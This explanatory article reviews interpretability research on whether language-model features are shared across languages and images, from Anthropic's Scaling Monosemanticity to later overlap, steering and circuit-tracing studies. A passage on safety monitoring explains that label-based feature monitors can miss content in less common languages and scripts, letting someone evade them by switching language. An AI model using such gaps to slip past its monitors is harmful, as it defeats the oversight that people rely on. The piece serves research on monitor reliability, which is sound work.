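# Features shared across languages and images in Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity

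## What Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, and how

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training adjusts its many numerical weights until the predictions are good, but doesn't produce an explanation of what the network has learned. Interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. One of its questions is whether a model uses separate machinery for each language or represents "bridge", "Brücke" and "мост" the same way somewhere inside.

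In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which they extracted millions of internal "features" from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They reported that many of these features respond to the same concept in several languages, and in both text and pictures. Eight months earlier, the group had used the same method on a one-layer transformer, and it was an open question whether the method would work on a model that people actually used. The team also posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026.

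### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind Claude, splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers, process each position separately.

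*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers pass information to one another. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a prediction of the next token.

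The stream has few dimensions for the amount of information it has to carry. In large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions, but a single MLP layer typically has four times that many neurons (the individual computing units). Elhage and colleagues calculate that the layers in the first half of a 50-layer transformer together contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The stream's individual coordinates also have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read and write it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers look for directions in the stream to learn what it contains.

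### More features than dimensions

A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that is meant to represent one concept or property. If a passage is about San Francisco, some layer adds a component along the San Francisco direction, and the size of that component is the feature's activation.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, which seems far too few for everything a language model appears to know. A model can represent many more features if their directions are only nearly at right angles, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with n, as Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*. However, these features interfere with one another. Levine illustrates this with five features in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring features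 are both active at strength 1, the combined vector extends 1.31 along each of them, and the extra 0.31 comes from the neighbour. Such errors stay tolerable as long as few features are active at once. This is likely for most concepts, since most sentences have nothing to do with San Francisco, immunology or bugs in Python.

Researchers call this packing superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks, whose features formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. The paper said it was "very unclear" how much of this would carry over to real networks. Templeton and colleagues took superposition as a working hypothesis.

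### The sparse autoencoder

A trained model doesn't come with a list of its feature directions. If it did, finding the active ones would be a fairly well-understood mathematical problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that estimates the directions and the activations together, using only a large sample of the model's internal vectors.

It has two steps. For each feature, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of the vector x, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. This gives the activation fᵢ(x). The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

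x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Here x is the residual stream at one token (scaled to a standard average size), x̂ is the rebuilt version, b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the direction belonging to feature i, and F is the number of features. The full set of features is the dictionary. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that make this loss as small as possible:

L = average over x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖ ]

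The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum after it penalises the total activity of the features, which pushes training towards solutions in which only a few are active on any token. λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity; Templeton and colleagues used 5. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the directions to match, without changing the reconstruction or reducing the number of active features. Neither formula includes a term for meaning, languages or pictures.

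The team applied this to the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer. The residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so working with it takes less compute, and they thought the middle layer was likely to contain interesting, abstract features. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activity. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did fire. The team trained the dictionaries on text similar to part of Sonnet's own training data. This text included no conversations in the chat format that Sonnet's users see, and the dictionaries were not trained on any images.

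This process gives each feature a number but no name. To label a feature, the researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly and propose an interpretation. For four features with simple interpretations, they also had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the text matched the label across roughly 1,000 activations of each feature. Strong activations matched the label very well, but weak ones matched it less closely. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, also activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The features are also not simply copies of individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

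### The Golden Gate Bridge in six more languages

The Golden Gate Bridge feature, number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, was also the main multilingual example. The researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. They removed any English in parentheses, because an English name could have activated the feature by itself, and ran each sentence through Sonnet. In all six languages, this feature had the highest average activation in the dictionary.

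Spelling cannot explain the result, because no string of characters appears in all six sentences. The Greek sentence spells the English words "Golden Gate" phonetically in Greek letters, while the Russian one translates their meaning. The Korean sentence gives both a phonetic spelling and an older name derived from Chinese.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is the strongest of several that fire on the word "Bridge" in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge". The next strongest fires on the word "bridge" in many languages, whichever bridge the text is about. Another fires on that word inside the names of specific bridges, such as the German Königin-Luise-Brücke. Features like these could be little more than an internal list of translations. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is harder to explain that way, because it responds to one object under names that are not all word-for-word translations of each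 other.

Still, the test used only one landmark and one sentence per language. A world-famous proper name is about the easiest concept to test, and Templeton and colleagues offered the exercise only as "a basic check". Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, however, called the features "multimodal and multilingual" without qualification.

### From text to photographs

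Sonnet accepts pictures as well as text, so the researchers also checked which features were active on a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. Some features fired strongly on many pictures regardless of what was in them, so the team discarded every feature that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The strongest remaining feature was the same Golden Gate Bridge feature that had fired on the Greek and Korean sentences. The next two respond in text to places in San Francisco and to the city's phone numbers, and the one after that to descriptions of landmarks and nature trails.

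The backdoor feature fires on text about backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. It also fires on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders and jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside, and on advertisements for keyloggers (devices or programs that record what somebody types). The text and pictures share something like secret access through an innocent-looking object, a much less obvious connection than the one between a bridge's name and its appearance.

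Pictures are a hard test because the autoencoder's directions and thresholds were fitted to text alone. Scaling Monosemanticity describes image activity as "dramatically off-distribution", meaning far outside anything the autoencoder was optimised for. If Sonnet represented visual content along directions unrelated to those for text, features learned from text should have stayed inactive on photographs or fired haphazardly. When the right feature fires on the right photograph, the most likely explanation is that Sonnet uses some of the same directions for both. The fit was imperfect, since some features fired on all sorts of pictures. The team chose its example images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so the paper gives no error rate.

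Before the 2024 work on Sonnet, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) had reported units in CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, that respond to a concept in both words and pictures. Its first example was a neuron that responds both to images of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". This is less surprising in CLIP because the visual part of the model learned by aligning images with matching text (*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, 2023), which encouraged something close to a shared code. The dictionaries for Sonnet were not trained to align images with text. Chris Olah worked on both the CLIP and Sonnet studies.

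### Three senses of "abstract"

Writers often call these features abstract, a word that covers three different findings. A feature can fire on the same concept in different languages, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in Russian and Greek. It can fire on both text and images, such as the bridge's name and a photograph of it. It can also fire on both concrete cases and general discussion. For example, a feature for security vulnerabilities fires on code that contains a weakness and on prose about security weaknesses in general.

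A feature that is abstract in one of these ways need not be abstract in the others, so evidence for one kind of abstraction is not automatically evidence for the rest. For example, a feature might respond to a word in twenty languages but never to a picture, or respond to both code and prose about code, but only when the prose is in English.

The connection between discussion of a thing and instances of it is arguably the most interesting of the three for safety. Developers want to know whether a model that behaved well in testing will also behave well in use. Templeton and colleagues hoped that interpretability could become a kind of "test set for safety", but this requires tools that keep working on inputs unlike the ones used to develop them. They were encouraged that a dictionary built from text carried over to images, and that the same features responded to both general discussion and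 particular instances. A dictionary trained on text about some danger might therefore also flag the danger itself. They called both observations "very preliminary" and warned against reading too much into them. Their caution seems right, because recognising a landmark in a photograph is far less demanding than catching every case in which a model deceives someone.

### Steering

The evidence so far only concerns when features are active. A feature could track a concept accurately even if the rest of the model didn't use it. To test for this, the researchers used steering, which means setting a feature to a chosen value while the model runs and observing how the output changes.

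To steer Sonnet, the researchers split the residual stream into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the error it leaves. They changed the value of one feature in the reconstruction, left the error as it was, added the two back together, and passed the result to the later layers. They did this at every token position. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature set to ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. It normally says it has no physical form when asked about it, but Anthropic reported that the steered model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself…". Anthropic let the public talk to this version for 24 hours. According to the company's note on the demonstration, when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

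A feature for errors in code was more informative because the researchers could both raise and lower it. When they raised it on a correct program, Sonnet produced an error message for a fault that did not exist. When they set it to a strongly negative value on a program with a misspelt variable, Sonnet predicted the output the program would have given without the mistake.

These experiments are strong evidence that the features influence the model's behaviour, but they have limits. To get interesting behaviour, the team typically had to push features outside their normal range, and extreme settings (a hundred times the maximum, say) made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. A feature's effect at ten times its natural maximum is only indirect evidence of its effect at ordinary strength. The examples also used English prompts and computer code, so they do not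 test whether the bridge feature has the same effect when Sonnet is reading or writing Greek. Later editing experiments took up that question.

### What the evidence leaves open

Levine asks whether sparse autoencoders in general recover features that the network really uses, or impose a new coordinate system that merely makes its activity easier to describe. The mathematical guarantees that would settle this rely on conditions that real networks violate, because their features tend to occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent experiment in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A convincing label is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the network uses the feature. This makes the steering results important,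 but the team steered only a small number of the features it had found.

Grading the texts on which a feature fires shows whether it fires on the wrong things, but not how often it fails to fire when its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues said they had no rigorous, scalable way to measure this, and used the six Wikipedia sentences as a stopgap. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) later used a better method in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a given feature, and counted how often the feature fired on them. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, most features did well, but of 1,347 with clear interpretations, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87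 with a million. These figures cannot be applied directly to Sonnet, but the trend is a concern because two of its three dictionaries were larger still.

Dictionaries are also more likely to have features for common concepts. Sonnet can name every London borough, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary, and whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data. If Greek or Vietnamese made up a small part of the text, which seems likely, the dictionary may have had few features for anything peculiar to those languages. Sonnet could then contain a good deal of language-specific structure that the dictionary missed. The bridge feature would still be shared, but it would be weaker evidence of how typical sharing is.

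Not all features were shared across programming languages. Features for basic Python syntax carried over to some extent to Java, a related language, but not to the more distant Haskell. The authors guessed that more abstract features would span more programming languages, but reported only one concrete example, a code error feature that fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme. It did not fire when a misspelling that triggered it in code appeared in an English sentence.

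The largest gap in Scaling Monosemanticity is that it doesn't quantify how widely features are shared across languages and images. It says that "many" features are multilingual and multimodal, but gives no percentage for either, and no figure for how much two translations of one text overlap in the features they activate. Later researchers measured that overlap directly. Anthropic graded four features, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but chose them because they were easy to interpret and said they were not meant to be representative of the rest.

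## Counting shared features in translated texts

To measure feature sharing, researchers run a text and its translation through a model and list the features active on each. Feature overlap, also known as the Jaccard index or intersection over union, is the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. It is 0 when the lists have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical.

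Suppose an English sentence activates 40 features, its French translation activates 50, and 30 features are active in both. Together, the two sentences activate 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 different features, so the overlap is 30/60 = 0.5. If an unrelated French sentence also activates 50 features but shares only 10 with the English one, the two activate 80 different features and the overlap is 10/80 = 0.125.

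The unrelated pair's 0.125 is the baseline needed to judge how much of the 0.5 comes from meaning. Even texts about entirely different subjects share some features, because some features respond to things that nearly every text contains, such as commas.

Overlap also depends on the lengths of the lists. In the example, it could not have exceeded 40/50 = 0.8, even if every English feature had also fired on the French. The limit is much lower for some languages. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya*, a study of a small model built for more than 70 languages, reports about 645 active features on an average Irish token and about 143 on an English one. Two lists of those lengths can't overlap by more than 0.22.

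### Translated paragraphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) measured how much the features active on translated texts overlapped in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They used 30 million features spread across all the layers, so they could compare overlap at different depths. The features came from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers.

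Anthropic researchers took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that fired anywhere in each version. They then calculated the overlap in features for each paragraph, pair of languages and layer. As a baseline, they calculated the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle, as one would expect if the early layers assemble tokens into words and the last layers choose tokens in a particular language. The Golden Gate Bridge results come from Sonnet's middle layer, the only one Templeton and colleagues studied, which is probably close to where sharing is most common.

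Haiku shared a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's post for general readers, puts Haiku's proportion at more than twice the smaller model's. This doesn't mean that Haiku shares most of its features. Each model also needs its own dictionary, so some of the difference could come from the dictionaries.

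Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee returned to these results that September in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), after noticing that overlap rose with the length of the text. One possible reason was an artifact of the measurement, since a longer text gives weak or accidental activations more chances to appear on both lists. The other was that the model builds up a richer representation of the content as it reads, and that this representation is similar across languages.

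Scaling Monosemanticity tests these explanations by comparing the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences. Accidental activations should affect both equally, because last sentences are no longer than first ones on average. But the last sentences overlapped more than the first in matching paragraphs, and less in unrelated ones. Accidental activations don't explain these differences, but a richer representation does, since more context should make translations more alike and different subjects easier to tell apart.

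This is good evidence that context matters, but it doesn't rule out that accidental activations contribute to the rise with length, because comparing single sentences removes length as a factor. The check also covered only English and French, and Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

### Changing the script but not the sentence

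Translating a text from English to Chinese changes its language, wording and script. Serbian makes it possible to change only the script, because Serbs write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a fixed rule converts one into the other.

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, counted shared features for 30 Serbian sentences, each written in two scripts, in five of Google's open Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion weights. The models split the two versions of a sentence into entirely different tokens, yet the average overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. From the smallest model to the largest, overlap for the same sentence rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while overlap for unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. This fits Anthropic's finding that the larger of its two models shared more features.

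A larger study followed. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases that native speakers checked. Karne ran them through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which features were active on the last token of each sentence, using a dictionary of 16,384 features at every layer. These are the averages over all 62 layers:

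| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

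The English sentence and the Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, yet their overlap of 0.39 is three times the baseline. It peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Many of these features therefore follow meaning across languages. But about three in five of the features active on either sentence fired on only one of them, so much of the model's activity still depends on how the sentence is written.

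The order of these results is more reliable than the exact values. With a dictionary 16 times larger, overlap fell throughout but the order stayed the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the figure for a change of script was 0.48 instead of 0.73. The method of combining tokens matters even more. When Karne took the maximum across all the tokens in a sentence instead of using the last token, overlap came close to 1 and no longer separated related sentences cleanly from unrelated ones. The 0.39 is not directly comparable with Anthropic's results for whole paragraphs.

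### Labels that work better in English

Dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. Karne tested whether labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, hold in other languages. The test covered features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content, such as "political leaders". Such a feature should also fire on the same content in Serbian.

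At layer 53, the deepest that Karne tested, the features missed 7.3% of the English paraphrases but 30.1% of the Serbian sentences. The Serbian miss rate was 25.6% in Latin script and 34.6% for the same sentences in Cyrillic. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The gap between English and Serbian was much smaller at layer 16, where the miss rates were 14.8% and 21.0%. Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text that are most common in the training data. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages and Serbian for less than 0.3%, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

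These results matter for safety monitoring. A developer might build a monitor that raises an alarm when a feature labelled "violent content" fires. The monitor could do well on English tests but miss much more violent content in Serbian, and the developer couldn't tell this from the label. Someone could then evade the monitor by switching languages. Even with a good label, the developer would have to test the feature in every language and script that users write in.

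The miss rates probably overstate the problem for a real monitor, though. Karne selected features because they fired on English and Russian, which favours those languages, and describes the gaps between languages as upper bounds. This selection bias doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. A monitor could also check every token instead of only the last, and a related feature might fire when the expected one doesn't.

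Karne examined 60 of the misses by hand and found the labelled concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the other cases, the feature had fired on English and Russian sentences that didn't contain the concept, so those misses were not failures to detect it. A monitor built on such a feature would raise false alarms in English as well as miss things in Serbian.

### Features for a single language

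Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for features specific to one language rather than shared across many. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, they introduced SAE-LAPE, a method that measures how often each feature fires in each language and how evenly its activity is spread across languages. They applied it to 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B. They counted a feature as language-specific if it fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in one language, and less than half as often in any other.

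Only 540 of about two million features qualified as language-specific, mostly in the middle to late layers. The rest weren't necessarily shared, since a feature for an unusual Korean idiom would fire far too rarely to qualify. Features common to nine or more of the languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found low overlap between translations in Haiku's first layers. The strict frequency rule may explain this apparent conflict, because features for particular words would reduce the overlap, but most would be too rare to count as language-specific.

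Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a simpler measure, a feature's average activation in one language minus its average in the others. Removing a language's top two features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but affected other languages far less. The features also responded to context, with the Spanish ones firing more strongly on a French or Korean noun when the words before it were Spanish. Some features overlapped between languages. In several layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

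Estimates of how many features are specific to one language depend heavily on the definition. Cohere Labs classified about 76% of Tiny Aya's features at one late layer as universal, 6% as specific to a script and 1.4% as specific to a language. The team first counted 941 language-specific features, 752 of them Irish, because Irish text activates so many features. After the team gave every language equal weight, 226 remained, 93 of them Irish.

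Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea of a common code most directly, in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They converted text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters, and compared the language-associated features it activated with those activated by the original script. Overlap was typically below 0.3, and overlap with English was close to zero. The separation persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion weights, even though they could translate the romanized text fairly well. Shuffling the words within a sentence changed the active features much less, which suggests that these features respond mainly to letters and words rather than grammar.

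The two studies counted different features, which may help explain why Verma and colleagues found an overlap below 0.3 while Karne found 0.73 for Serbian. Karne counted every active feature, whereas Verma and colleagues counted only features they had selected for firing mainly in particular languages, which left out the ones most likely to carry shared meaning. The texts also differed. Serbs use both of their scripts every day, whereas a model rarely encounters Hindi or Chinese text that software has converted into Latin letters. The two results are compatible if a model represents much of a sentence's meaning with shared features and keeps a separate set for the form of the text. Verma and colleagues are right that this is not a single unified code, but their measurement can't show how much of the rest is shared.

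### What a count leaves out

All of these numbers depend on the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one dictionary with its best counterpart in another. Only 30% of the features had a close match in dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in smaller dictionaries for a much smaller model. Many of the unmatched features had clear interpretations, so one dictionary can lack features that another contains. Autoencoders with the kind of sparsity penalty Templeton and colleagues used were more consistent.

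This doesn't invalidate a comparison with unrelated text, since both measurements use the same dictionary. But a different dictionary could give a different overlap, and the features behind it would certainly differ. The overlap also depends on the dictionary's training text. According to *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), most sparse autoencoders are trained only on English data, and training them on several languages strengthens the representations that languages share. An English-only dictionary could therefore understate sharing. It could also overstate it by missing language-specific features, as Sonnet's dictionaries may have done.

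A count of active features also can't show whether the model uses them. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified 27 features that seemed multilingual. Twenty were active in all three languages, but only ten had enough influence in every language to appear in the team's map of how the model reached its answer.

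## Editing shared features to see what they do

An attribution graph maps which features influenced each other and the output on a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to propose how Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in three languages, then edited the features to test the proposal.

### How circuit tracing works

Most of a model's neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Circuit tracing therefore starts with a replacement model, in which 30 million features replace Haiku's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and any later one. The researchers add an error term wherever the replacement model's activity differs from Haiku's. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns, which set how much each token position draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed.

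Once attention is fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight, which measures how strongly that feature's output raises or lowers the second. Each influence becomes an arrow in the graph. Most arrows contribute little to the output, so the researchers remove them, along with features that contribute little, and then group features with related meanings by hand.

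For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". This is only a hypothesis about Haiku, because the graph describes the stand-in model. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". The team got satisfying insight from tracing only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the examples it published are the successes.

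### The opposite of "small"

The task in the three prompts was to give the opposite of "small", "petit" and "小". Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next word had to be the answer. Haiku needed an operation (find the antonym), an operand (small) and an output language.

According to the graphs, early-layer features represent small size at the word "small" or its translation. At the end of the prompt, middle-layer features represent the request for an antonym. Together they activate features for saying a word that means "large". In French, Haiku first has to assemble "contraire" from several tokens, but then it uses the same multilingual features. Separate features detect the prompt's language from the quotation mark and other cues, and help select "grand" or "大" as the word for "large".

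The researchers then changed the operation, the operand and the output language separately. To change the operation, they replaced the antonym features in all three prompts with synonym features from the English prompt "A synonym of 'small' is". Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. To change the operand, they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt, and Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. To change the output language, they replaced the features that detect the prompt's language with those for a different language. Haiku still gave the antonym of "small", but in the new language.

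The first two swaps are good evidence that Haiku uses the shared features, because features found in English had the same effect in French and Chinese sentences. The earlier steering of the Golden Gate Bridge feature couldn't show this because the published examples were in English.

The synonym swap only began to work when the researchers set the synonym features to about four times their activation on the original synonym prompt, and they used six times for the experiment. The threshold was similar in all three languages, which is consistent with a shared mechanism, but the edited features may be only part of what Haiku normally uses. Only ten of the 27 multilingual features appeared in the graphs for all three languages.

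The graphs also miss a crucial step. The antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" partly by changing attention patterns, which the method can't explain because it copies them from Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of "counterexample" that exposes a weakness in their approach.

### A language of thought, or English?

In its post for general readers, Anthropic described a conceptual space shared between languages and suggested that Claude has a kind of universal "language of thought". Philosophers use this phrase for an inner code distinct from any spoken language. The swaps support the narrower claim that Haiku answers a few simple questions with features common to three languages. Those features could still be essentially English features that the model also uses to process French and Chinese.

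Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested this possibility in Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta whose training data was about 90% English. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final decoding step to a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. When the largest model translated the French "fleur" and similar words into Chinese, the lens gave no sensible answer in the first 40 of the model's 80 layers. It favoured the English word, here "flower", in layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese word in the last ten.

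Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model works with concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because of the training data. This could explain why the model appears to translate through English. The logit lens detects only the part of a vector that lines up with the directions for output words. In the middle layers, most of the vector lay outside those directions and could carry context or information about the target language.

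Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) went further in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, arguing that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English. They had four open models write whole sentences in other languages, then checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens first. For Mandarin, it did for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, and 71% in Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English. In Aya and Llama, nouns and verbs appeared in English first much more often than grammatical words did.

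Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals. Steering directions calculated from English sentences generally worked best, even when the prompt and output were in another language. They argue that all languages would have worked about equally well if the models used a universal space. But English sentences might give a cleaner estimate of a shared direction because the models know English best. Another of their experiments, in which they blended a model's internal states for the same question about a capital city in two languages, suggests that the languages share content. The model's accuracy generally stayed between its accuracy in each language alone.

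Lindsey and colleagues take the middle position that Haiku's features are multilingual but English is its default output. In their graphs, the features for saying "large" often act more strongly on the English word than on its translations, which depend more on language-specific features. The English quotation-mark features work mostly by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress the English word. This suggests that Haiku needs an extra push to answer in French or Chinese, not that it composes an answer in English and then translates it.

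Newer evidence also separates the default language from the content. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took passages that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 4B, copying the layer 16 state from a run translating into English switched the output to English, and this worked just as well when that run used an unrelated passage. The copied state at that layer therefore carried an instruction to use English but no detectable content. Content began to transfer at layer 17, and the choice of a specific language other than English began to transfer only at layer 24.

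The same order appeared in two other models. It fits the idea that the model defaults to English better than the idea that it first produces a full draft in English. However, Qian and Scherrer edited only the last token, so the model may have computed the content earlier at other positions.

### Training without English

All these models had seen a lot of English, so they can't show whether a shared space depends on it. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the English share from 90% down to an equal 20%. They also trained one model on equal parts of the other four languages, with no English.

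To measure sharing, they calculated what fraction p of a feature's active text samples came from each language, and then the entropy of those fractions:

H = −Σ p · log p

They scaled this from 0 to 1, where 0 means a feature is active in one language and 1 means it is equally active in all five. A feature divided evenly between two languages would score 0.43. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model trained without English followed the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6.

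So a shared space can form without English or any other dominant language. Harrasse and colleagues call it a fundamental property of the architecture, but this overstates their evidence, since they mainly varied the training data and the pattern was absent from their 4-layer models. The more English a model was trained on, the more its features associated with other languages overlapped with English ones. These results fit Wendler and colleagues' idea of shared concepts with an English bias better than the claim that models need to think in English. However, the main models had fewer than 180 million weights, and much larger ones could behave differently.

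### Shared grammar

Grammar is a harder test for shared features than translations of "small", because languages mark grammar so differently. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features for number, gender, tense and other categories in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using text in 23 languages. For each category and language, they trained a simple classifier to detect the category from the model's middle layer, then found the 32 features that most influenced the classifier.

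Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the accuracy of the classifiers for Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features lowered it to 64%.

This shows what the classifiers relied on, but Llama may rely on something else when it writes, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed single features while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to turn a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural, usually without affecting other grammatical categories. This didn't work for every category, and the researchers had to adjust the strength of the change for different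 concepts and languages. Some features with a large effect on a classifier had less effect on Llama's writing.

### Shared but not interchangeable

A feature can be active in two languages without the model using it the same way in both. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this with school mathematics problems that a model had solved correctly in six languages. For a pair of languages, they took the features active in both and replaced their values in one language with their values in the other. If the features are interchangeable, this should barely change the model's prediction of the next token.

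They did this with two kinds of dictionary for each of five models. One came from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The other came from a "geometry-invariant" autoencoder, whose training also rewarded similar activations for the same problem in any language. The new dictionaries made the languages look more alike at almost every layer. But they made swaps less disruptive, per feature swapped, at only some of them:

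| Model | Active features shared, ordinary dictionary | Layers where the new dictionary made swaps less disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |

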